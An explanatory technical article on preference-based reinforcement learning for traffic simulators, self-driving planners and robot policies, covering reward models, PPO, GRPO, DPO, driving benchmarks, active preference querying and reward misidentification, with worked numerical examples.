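# Preference-based reinforcement learning for traffic simulation, self-driving planners and robot policies

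## How choices between trajectories train a driving or robot policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a policy, the model that chooses what a vehicle or robot does next, on judgements about which of two behaviours is better. A rater watches two short clips of driving, or two attempts by a robot arm to pick up a cup, and marks the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make behaviour like the preferred one more likely. The method came to prominence on simulated robots and video games, before chatbot developers used it to turn text predictors into assistants.

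Engineers now apply preference-based reinforcement learning to traffic models, planners and robot policies. A traffic model controls the other road users in a simulator, so that developers can test a self-driving car among vehicles and pedestrians that behave plausibly. A planner chooses the self-driving car's own path and speed. Both usually output a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A robot policy outputs movements of an arm, a hand or legs.

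Traffic models, self-driving planners and robot policies usually start with imitation learning, in which the policy copies recorded human behaviour. Traffic models learn from tracks of real road users, planners from logs of human-driven cars, and robots from demonstrations in which a person steers the arm. The recordings show what the human did next, which the policy learns to predict. Imitation also makes the policy good enough for raters to compare its trajectories usefully, since a planner with random weights would crash in both. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did start with untrained policies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, but they worked in simulators, where a fall does no damage.

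### What imitation leaves out

In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the turn towards preferences and rewards to the weaknesses of copying human drivers. Small errors accumulate because the policy trains only on scenes that human drivers reached, but on the road its own actions affect which scenes it meets. If it drifts ten centimetres to the left, few recordings show a car in that position, and even fewer show how to get back, so its next output is slightly worse and the drift grows. The survey gives the example of a minor lane-centring error that ends with the car off the road.

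Distance from the recording is also a poor measure of quality. A car half a metre to the left of the recorded path has the same displacement error as one half a metre to the right, though one of them may clip a parked van. Yang and colleagues describe two trajectories equally far from the human's, one smooth and the other full of hard braking and acceleration. An imitation loss penalises them equally, though a passenger would prefer the smooth one.

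Good driving is hard to specify as a reward. Lin and Brown (2026) explain in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that a reward for reaching the destination is easy to specify, but it leaves out the safety margins and restraint that drivers take for granted, and a policy that maximises it can become dangerous. People who cannot write a rule for good driving can often still recognise which of two examples is better. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

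### From a comparison to a number

A comparison is not yet something an algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every behaviour a hidden score, here called its reward r, and ties the scores of two behaviours A and B to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

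where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted preference for A is 69%.

A reward model is a neural network that supplies these rewards. Engineers fit it by collecting preference pairs, each consisting of two behaviours and a label for the better one, and minimising the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If the network gave A a probability of 69% and the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B instead, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction is larger. After training on enough pairs, the network can score behaviour that no rater has seen.

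The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label just as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so the scale has no fixed zero and no threshold for an acceptable trajectory. Even when both trajectories are dangerous, the label still marks one as preferred. This matters more for driving than for most tasks, and it is one reason a preference label alone is weak evidence of safety.

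Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels per task to train policies on eight simulated robot tasks, and the policies performed nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. Contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, typically answering in three to five seconds, and could also call the clips equal or decline to judge. When fitting the reward model, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They also supplied about 1,300 comparisons themselves to train an agent to keep level with other cars in the Atari racing game Enduro, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. The agent stayed almost exactly even with the other cars for much of the time, though changes of background disrupted this.

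The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale. Lin and Brown tested cases where they do not. In one simulated running task, most users wanted a speed of zero and the rest wanted a speed of five, and the majority supplied ten times as much data. The fitted reward model overrated the slow trajectories. Lin and Brown also proved that once one group's share of the data passes a threshold, the model's ranking matches that group's, and the minority's labels no longer affect it.

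### Reinforcement learning on the fitted score

Once engineers have a reward model, they can use it to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, has long been widely used for this. The current policy first produces a batch of rollouts, each a run from some starting scene, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the score the policy could have expected from each situation. An action's advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

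"Proximal" refers to a limit on how much each round of training changes the policy. In a typical setting, once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was when the batch was collected, making it even more likely doesn't improve the training score. Schulman and colleagues tested versions with and without the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with the limit averaged 0.82, while the version without it averaged −0.39, worse than random, because single large updates wrecked the policy.

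Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, introduced it as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. The policy produces several samples from the same starting point, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a planner proposes four trajectories for one junction and they score 8, 6, 4 and 6, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, computed with the group size as the divisor, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0, so training reinforces the first trajectory, suppresses the third and leaves the other two alone.

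Because of the division, scores of 6.1, 6.0, 5.9 and 6.0 give exactly the same four advantages, so a difference that no passenger would notice can change the policy as much as a difference between yielding and cutting in. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards groups with little variation, but notes that without the division, rare successes on hard problems count for less. If all four trajectories score 6, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues describe this as common in driving, because a policy that has just been trained by imitation tends to propose near-copies of one manoeuvre, and all of them score well in routine scenes. GRPO is nonetheless the basis of most of the reinforcement learning they surveyed. In much of that work, the scores come from rules or other models instead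 of raters, but the advantages are calculated the same way.

### The penalty for straying, and over-optimisation

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what its raters compared. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that scores highest, and some of what it finds will score highly because the reward model is wrong. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the training score after the behaviour it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

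In an early case, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training, and agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless volleys. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this. A later section, on preferences inferred from recorded traffic, gives a measured curve for driving. Hand-built scores can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues warn that a composite score for safety, progress and comfort can rise because the policy exploits the easiest component, so they want gains reported separately for each component.

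The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is normally the policy as imitation left it. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's choices differ in probability from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of that difference. PPO's own limit does a different job, because it restrains each update relative to the policy that collected the batch, and a long series of small steps can still lead far away.

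The effect of β is easier to see in the solution than in the objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each behaviour's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the total to one. If the reference policy produced the earlier trajectories, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, equally often, the optimal policy with β at 0.5 produces the better one about five times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the ratio is nearly 3,000 to one. If the reward model was wrong about the gap of 0.8, the first policy still chooses the lower-scored trajectory about one time in six, while the second almost never does.

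Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty because it preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Traffic models need variety, because a simulator in which every driver merges in the same way tests very little. But a behaviour with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability after the multiplication, however good it is, so this kind of preference training cannot supply an evasive manoeuvre that imitation never taught. The penalty also carries over whatever the human drivers did badly, unless the reward is strong enough to outweigh it.

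### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the reward model altogether. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, the reward can equally be read off from the policy: it equals β × ln(new probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the starting situation. In a preference pair both behaviours start from the same situation, so that term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write P for the new policy's probability of a behaviour and Q for the reference policy's, with w marking the preferred behaviour and l the rejected one:

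DPO loss = −ln σ( β × ( ln(P_w / Q_w) − ln(P_l / Q_l) ) )

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.30, and β is 0.5. Before training, P equals Q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training reverses the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.20, the logarithms become 0.41 and −0.41. Their difference times β is 0.41, σ of that is 0.60, and the loss falls to 0.51. Each pair also has a weight, which is largest when the policy ranks the two trajectories most wrongly. Here it falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

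DPO takes little compute because it trains on a file of preference pairs, without rollouts during training, a reward model or a value function. According to Yang and colleagues, the driving methods built on it differ mainly in where they get the pairs and how they adapt the loss to driving. DPO was originally tested on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using language models with up to six billion parameters, so those results alone are weak evidence about how well it works for driving.

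The loss can fall while the preferred behaviour becomes rarer, because it depends on the gap between the two ratios. If both trajectories in the example drop to a probability of 0.10, the rejected one's ratio has fallen further, so the loss falls to 0.60. But the policy has also moved 0.30 of its probability onto other trajectories, and the pair gives no information about those. In a reinforcement learning run, the reward model would at least score them once the policy began to produce them.

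### Where driving and robotics differ from text

These algorithms came to driving largely from work on language models, but they can't always be applied directly to trajectories. A language model picks each word from a finite list, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. A trajectory is continuous and has to stay within the physical limits of tyres, motors and joints. Some planners divide motion into a vocabulary of discrete moves and then use the same methods as for text. Others refine random noise into a trajectory over several steps and need adapted versions of GRPO.

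Other people also act in the scene, so whether a merge was good depends on how the car behind responded to it. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture judgements like this, such as whether a yield was well timed.

A bad trajectory, unlike a bad paragraph, can injure someone, often someone other than the rater or the passenger. A cyclist whom the car passes at forty centimetres, for example, has no say in the comparison. Raters who watch a clip of a few seconds may well prefer the fast, close pass, because most such passes end without a collision. Preference labels record how the behaviour looked to raters, so collision rates have to be measured separately.

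### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the tester gives the policy a recorded scene and scores the trajectory it outputs, commonly by distance from what the human did. The policy's output does not change what happens next. Waymo's rater feedback score, covered in a later section, is also open-loop, but it measures closeness to trajectories that experts rated highly instead. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the scene it then faces, so errors can accumulate and other road users can respond.

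Open-loop displacement error has a poor record as a measure of driving quality. *NAVSIM* (2024) recounts that a small network without camera input reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, from the car's own motion alone. About three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes are simple straight driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven planners and found no significant link between displacement error and closed-loop driving score.

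NAVSIM itself is one of the two public test suites that recur in this field. The planner sees one real moment from recorded traffic and commits to a trajectory for four seconds. A simulated car then follows that trajectory while the other road users replay what they did on the day, whatever the car does. The result is a score out of one, usually printed as a percentage:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

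NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. EP is progress along the route relative to what a strong rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC checks that the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and C measures comfort. A plan with 80% of the possible progress and full marks elsewhere scores 0.92. A stationary car with full marks on everything but progress still scores 0.58. On the standard test set, human drivers average 94.8 out of 100, while a car that holds its speed and heading averages 20.6.

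NAVSIM has limits, which its designers acknowledge. It does not model how others react or how errors accumulate. It also does not count a rear-end collision into the tested car as that car's fault, so a planner loses little of its score by braking without regard to the traffic behind it. Version 2 adds more rules and a second stage. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the second stage tests the planner in artificially generated follow-up scenes, the scenes nearest to where its first plan ended count most, and the two stages' scores are multiplied. Version 2 also waives any rule that the human driver broke in the same scene.

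Bench2Drive, from Jia and colleagues (2024), is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator, with traffic that reacts. It has 220 short routes built around 44 kinds of difficult situation. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that finishes a route but hits one car and runs one red light therefore scores 42. A planner that finishes but hits a pedestrian scores 50, whereas it would score zero under NAVSIM. The success rate counts only routes completed with no infraction.

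NAVSIM and Bench2Drive mostly agree on how planners rank. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners with results on both. SafeDrive was the clearest exception. It had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say loses points for slowness in closed-loop driving. That explanation is doubtful, because the scoring protocol they used leaves slowness out of the driving score, and two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM beat it on Bench2Drive. The gap is wider in the results that Yang and colleagues collected for planners refined after imitation learning. One of these, EvaDrive, scores 94.9 on NAVSIM, slightly above the human drivers, but completes 40% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

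Closed-loop scores need checking as well. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a planned trajectory into steering, often overrides the planner and steers towards the next point on the route. With the override switched off, on a ten-route subset, the driving score of the planner UniAD fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy planner that ignored its sensors and followed the route at constant speed scored 48.57 under the default settings. Across eight models, the suite's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. This is because a stopped car passes every smoothness test, so reinforcement learning on that score would produce a policy that stays stopped.

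## Learning a driving reward from a few well-chosen questions

Christiano and colleagues fitted neural networks to hundreds of comparisons per task. In the same year, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied comparisons to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, using a much simpler reward. They asked for comparisons instead of demonstrations because some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of an arm with many joints. They added that a learned reward depends strongly on which scenes and trajectories the person sees, so their algorithm generated its own pairs of simulated drives among other moving vehicles and searched for the pair whose answer would narrow down the reward most.

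### A weighted sum and a belief about its weights

The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities that an engineer defines in advance and a program computes from the trajectory. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built on the 2017 method and used four features for driving: position in the lane, speed, heading and distance to other cars. If φ₁ to φ₄ are the feature values of a drive and w₁ to w₄ their weights, then

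reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The person's answers determine only the weights. Doubling all four changes no ranking, so the method caps their overall size.

The method keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, called a belief, rather than a single best guess. Bıyık and Sadigh approximated this belief with 1,000 samples. In each round, the person sees two drives from the same starting scene and picks one. The method then multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer, which it calculates with the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section. It then searches for the next pair of drives to show.

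A reward with two features is enough to show the effect of one answer. Suppose the features are speed and clearance from other cars, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two weights add up to one. If s is the weight on speed, clearance has weight 1 − s. At the start, every s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Drive A overtakes closely, with a speed of 0.9 and a clearance of 0.3, while drive B hangs back, with 0.5 and 0.7. The difference in reward is

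R(A) − R(B) = 0.4 × s − 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.8s − 0.4

so A is better only for someone whose s is above 0.5. If the person picks B and never makes mistakes, the upper half of the range is gone. A good next question splits what remains. A drive with speed 0.9 and clearance 0.4 beats one with speed 0.3 and clearance 0.6 only if s is above 0.25, so either answer halves the range again. Five such answers leave one thirty-second of it.

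Because people make mistakes, a real answer only lowers the probability of the weights that are inconsistent with it. If the differences above add up over ten time steps, someone with s = 0.9 has a reward difference of 3.2 in favour of A, and the formula gives a 4% chance that this person still picks B. For someone with s = 0.1, the chance of picking B is 96%. An answer of B therefore makes s = 0.9 about 25 times less likely relative to s = 0.1, but still possible.

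### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by the "volume" of belief that the answer would remove. If a set of weights gives an answer probability p, that answer removes a share 1 − p of those weights' probability. For each of the two possible answers, the algorithm averages this share over the current belief. The smaller average is the question's score, and the algorithm looks for the pair of drives with the highest score. Using the smaller average guards against questions that would be useful only if the person gave an unlikely answer. With error-free answers, the choice between A and B scores 0.5. A pair in which one drive is both faster and further from other cars scores zero, since everyone would pick the same one.

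Volume is an imperfect measure of how informative a question is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair of identical drives also scores 0.5, the maximum, because every set of weights gives each answer a probability of one half. The answer then scales all the probabilities down equally, so the belief does not change. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues) reports that later work did better by maximising the information gained from each answer, which is zero for identical drives. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) starts from information gain and proposes a more general criterion. Such a criterion seems justified because the exact weights matter only as far as they change the driving. In the two-feature example, s = 0.30 and s = 0.31 would select the same drive in nearly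 every scene, so a question that separates them wastes the person's time.

Informative questions can also be bizarre. Katz and colleagues show one in which the person must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and starts to reverse. The answer separates the weight on collisions from the weight on staying in lane, but it gives little idea of how the person wants to be driven. They instead drew two sets of weights that were far apart but both likely under the current belief, and showed the person the best drive under each.

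In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the intended reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new drives for those questions. When they tried it with real people, it learned similar rewards for the participants, according to Katz and colleagues, and a more expressive set of features might be needed to tell drivers apart. Similar weights on a few features are therefore weak evidence that people want the same driving.

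Katz and colleagues tested this by adding one feature that a small neural network learned from each person's answers. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 chosen questions and then the same 75 test questions. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

### Batches of questions

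The original method was slow because it had to update the belief and solve an optimisation problem before every question. Bıyık and Sadigh measured 79.2 seconds per driving question, so someone who answers 150 questions waits more than three hours. They cut the time per question to about 5.5 seconds by producing ten questions at once and updating the belief only after all ten answers. Part of the gain came from using a pool of 500,000 pairs of drives sampled in advance, whereas the original method ran a new search each time.

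Choosing the ten most informative questions separately would produce ten near-copies. The best of the four selection rules that Bıyık and Sadigh tried starts with the 200 most informative candidates and repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar questions until ten remain. In an abstract test problem, this needed more questions than choosing one at a time but fewer than choosing at random. Their theoretical guarantee is more pessimistic, allowing for ten times as many questions as choosing one at a time, because it assumes that only the best question in each batch provides any information. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also balances informativeness and variety, using determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items, and reports better performance than with the simpler rules.

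Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions each about driving. After 70 questions, the learned reward produced driving that the researchers describe as safe and sensible, although they fixed the car's speed and used the reward only to control steering. Eight of the ten people had similar reward weights. Of the other two, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable to maintain speed.

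Both answers are legitimate preferences about a simulation in which nobody gets hurt, and the method turned them into weights as it would any other answers. A weighted sum makes this worse because it gives everything a finite penalty, even collisions. In the features that Katz and colleagues list, a car loses one point per time step on speed when it is stationary, and one point on collision avoidance when it is exactly on top of another car. With equal weights, a planner would score better by driving through the other car for one step than by waiting for two. More questions would make the weights more accurate, but they would not prohibit collisions.

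### Rewards that predict choices for the wrong reason

With four hand-written features, an engineer can see what the reward depends on. A neural network learns its own features, some of which may only correlate with what people care about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls the result reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but a policy that maximises it performs badly on the true reward.

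Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks, in which an arm had to reach a target, bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They wrote a true reward for each task, trained an expert policy on it, and added varying amounts of noise to the expert to get both good and bad trajectories. They then used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories for training. This setting favours reward learning, because it provides far more labels than most human studies can collect and all the information needed to work out the true reward. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one, and compared how often each succeeded.

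| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failure came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning. On the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The algorithm had found useless behaviour that scored very highly on the learned reward.

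In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. If the difference is positive in front of the face, a spoon 20 cm in front is at +20, a spoon at the mouth is at 0, and a spoon 20 cm behind the head is at −20. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where reducing the signed difference also reduces the distance. The policy moved the spoon behind the head because the signed difference is lower there than at the mouth, which made the reward higher.

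In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it also gave a positive weight to the speed of one joint, so the arm could earn a large reward by spinning. Held-out comparisons could not expose such errors because they came from the same collection of trajectories as the training comparisons. Even reward models with more than 99% accuracy sometimes produced bad policies.

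A reward for driving could go wrong in the same way. If raters prefer cars that keep their distance, and those cars are also the slow ones in the clips, a model that rewards slowness will predict the raters' choices well. A planner that maximises this reward may then drive dangerously slowly on a motorway, even though no rater approved of that behaviour.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the problem to a failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that in this kind of failure, agents have the correct reward throughout training, whereas in reward misidentification the learned reward itself is wrong.

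One remedy is to give the reward model fewer inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds, which did not affect the true reward for reaching, performance improved drastically. The more of these irrelevant inputs they left in, the worse the policy did. But an engineer has to know which inputs are irrelevant, since they also found that hiding relevant information made misidentification worse, as did errors in the preference labels.

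They also recommend wider coverage in the data and further questions chosen as training goes on. A single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the signed difference, but someone has to think of including it. The method of Sadigh and colleagues could find such a question only if its features included both explanations, and a neural network has no list of rival explanations to choose between. Fresh comparisons of the policy's own behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues used against the endless volleys in Pong, reveal the error, but only after the policy has run the bad behaviour. In a simulator that is a small drawback.

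### Asking raters for reasons

Another way to separate the explanations is to ask the rater. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people after each comparison of two drives which feature was most responsible for their choice. In their model, a person is more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two drives.

A person's reason for a choice can make an otherwise useless comparison informative. In the two-feature example, suppose one drive has a speed of 0.8 and a clearance of 0.7, and the other has 0.5 and 0.6. Everyone prefers the first because it scores higher on both features, so the choice alone gives no information about s. But if the person says that clearance mattered most, then (1 − s) × 0.1 must be larger than s × 0.3, which puts s below 0.25.

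Basu and colleagues tested this with ten students who had at least a year of driving experience. Each student answered 40 questions about simulated drives with seven features, 20 ordinary and 20 with reasons. In ten new scenes, the participants compared the best drive under each of their two learned rewards. They chose the drive based on the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time, and also rated it higher on safety and efficiency combined. Basu and colleagues did not measure safety separately, and they had already excluded candidate rewards that encouraged the car to crash.

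Having to name a feature may also have made people more careful. Estimates from a pilot by Basu and colleagues imply that, when the rewards of two drives differ by 0.5, people pick the one with the higher reward 69% of the time with ordinary questions and 94% of the time when they also give a reason. Some of this difference may come from the algorithm's selection of pairs that differed in only a few features. In simulations, letting people answer "I don't know" about the reason also helped. But when Basu and colleagues built this option into how the algorithm chose questions, most of the benefit of asking for reasons disappeared.

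Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural reward model on raters' reasons as well as their preferences. Their simulated robot crosses off-road terrain to a goal while avoiding obstacles. Existing policies and planners generated the clips in advance, so no algorithm selected informative questions. For each of 350 pairs of clips, raters marked the better path and ticked reasons such as safe clearance, smoothness or a shorter path. The network has one output for the reward and another that predicts the ticked reasons. Nayak and colleagues then added the learned reward, at a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal safely.

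The study compared four ways of training the reward model, varying both the reasons and a smoothness penalty that discourages large rewards and abrupt changes in reward between steps. Success meant reaching the goal in time without a collision. Three annotators also chose between matched pairs of paths without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen by annotators, weight 0.1 | Chosen by annotators, weight 0.2 |
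|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and smoothness penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Preferences alone helped little. In a separate comparison, a policy trained only on the hand-written reward succeeded in 67.5% of runs, about as often as the policies in the first row. Asking raters for reasons clearly helped, but the smoothness penalty did at least as well without requiring anything more from them. Combining the two kept the robot furthest from obstacles at both weights, but at a weight of 0.2 the robot reached the goal less often than with the penalty alone.

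The ranking of the better variants is uncertain because there were only three annotators and the differences were small. The network's use of the reasons is also weaker than in Basu and colleagues' method, where a reason directly changes the belief about the reward's weights. In Nayak and colleagues' network, the reasons and the reward share a hidden layer but have separate outputs, so the network can learn to predict "safe clearance" correctly while its reward still depends on something else, such as low speed. Checking for this would require testing the reward on paths where safe clearance and low speed do not occur together. Tien and colleagues' policies produced a similar test by accident when they moved the spoon behind the head.

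## Training traffic simulators on human judgements of realism

In the studies so far, raters judged which behaviour was better. Developers of traffic simulators instead want behaviour that resembles real traffic, including bad driving such as pulling out without looking, at about the rate at which it happens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) asked raters which simulated traffic looked most realistic and trained three traffic models on the answers. They call the method TrafficRLHF and describe their labels as the first dataset of this kind for traffic.

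### Three traffic models and their errors

Road tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so developers do much of their testing in simulation. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and billions of miles in simulation.

The simplest way to fill a simulator with traffic is to replay recordings, as NAVSIM does, but replayed cars do not react. Cars that follow hand-written rules can react, but *BITS* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is hard to write rules that produce varied yielding and cutting in across many real scenes. Traffic models trained by imitation learning are more varied, but their errors accumulate, and every vehicle in the scene can drift at once. Driving logs also contain almost no collisions or road departures, so they provide few examples of drivers getting out of trouble.

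Cao and colleagues worked with three models of this kind. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTG, which starts from random values for a vehicle's acceleration and turning and removes the noise in 100 steps until a plausible trajectory remains. The user can add guidance, which is a rule such as "no collisions" or "reach this waypoint" written as a formula that measures how well a trajectory obeys it. At each step, CTG shifts the trajectory to improve this measure. It generates several trajectories this way and keeps the one that obeys the rule best.

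BITS, from Xu and colleagues, uses one network to predict where on the map a vehicle is likely to head next and another to drive it there. It then forecasts what the neighbouring vehicles will do and picks the candidate trajectory with the lowest penalty for collisions and leaving the road.

The third model, *TrafficGen* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022), places vehicles on an empty map one at a time and then generates a trajectory for each. In the original tests on Waymo recordings, 7.5% of vehicles collided when TrafficGen generated nine seconds of driving at once, and 4.9% when it replanned every second. Cao and colleagues retrained it on nuScenes, the dataset already used to train CTG and BITS.

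### From 500 judgements to a reward

Cao and colleagues used CTG to generate five futures for each of 500 nuScenes scenes, with guidance against collisions. A rater watched videos of the five and picked the most realistic, or answered that none was realistic. Cao and colleagues consider anyone with driving experience qualified to do this after a short introduction to the interface.

Each pick produces four preference pairs, because the chosen future beats each of the other four. If the rater rejects all five, the recorded future counts as preferred to each of them, which produces five pairs. The 500 scenes therefore yield between 2,000 and 2,500 pairs.

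These pairs carry less information than 2,000 separate comparisons would. Raters did not rank the futures they did not pick, and one careless pick makes four labels unreliable. When a rater rejected the generated futures, the labels depend on the assumption that a recording is always more realistic, because the rater did not judge the recording. Cao and colleagues do not report how often this happened, how many raters took part or how well they agreed.

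The reward model consists of CTG's encoder, which processes the map and the vehicles' positions, and a small network that outputs a score for each time step. The reward of a future is the average of these scores, so the model can handle futures of any length. Cao and colleagues fitted the model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The last layer limits every score to between −1 and 1, so two futures can differ by at most 2 and the predicted preference never exceeds 88%. Averaging also dilutes short events. A collision that affects the scores for one second out of ten can lower the reward by at most 0.2, which moves a predicted preference from 50% to 55%.

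Fine-tuning used a version of PPO with a mixed objective:

training objective = original objective + α × learned reward

The original objective keeps the model close to recorded traffic, much as other preference training uses a penalty to keep the model close to a reference policy. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.1 for CTG, 0.3 for TrafficGen and 0.5 for BITS.

### Fewer failures, and one result in the other direction

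Cao and colleagues tested the models on 100 nuScenes scenes that they had not used for training. They used two measures from earlier work, and lower is better on both. The failure rate is the average share of vehicles in a scene that collide or leave the road. Realism deviation is the distance between the simulated and recorded distributions, averaged over three quantities: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes.

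| Guidance for CTG | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Realism deviation before | Realism deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| Target speed | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| No collision | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| No leaving the road | 0.455 | 0.214 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Goal waypoint | 0.387 | 0.341 | 0.564 | 0.734 |

Fine-tuning helped most with guidance against collisions, the setting in which raters had judged CTG's futures, where it cut the failure rate by 80%. It changed little with a speed limit. With goal waypoints, failures fell slightly but realism deviation rose by almost a third.

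Cao and colleagues suggest that guidance towards a goal position or speed may have overpowered the learned reward. That fits the waypoint result, but the deviation fell when traffic was guided towards a target speed. Over-optimisation is another possible explanation, since the raters had never judged traffic steering towards waypoints. The learned reward for the waypoint runs would help to distinguish between these explanations. If it improved while the driving became less realistic, the reward model was wrong. Cao and colleagues report the learned reward only for traffic guided to avoid collisions.

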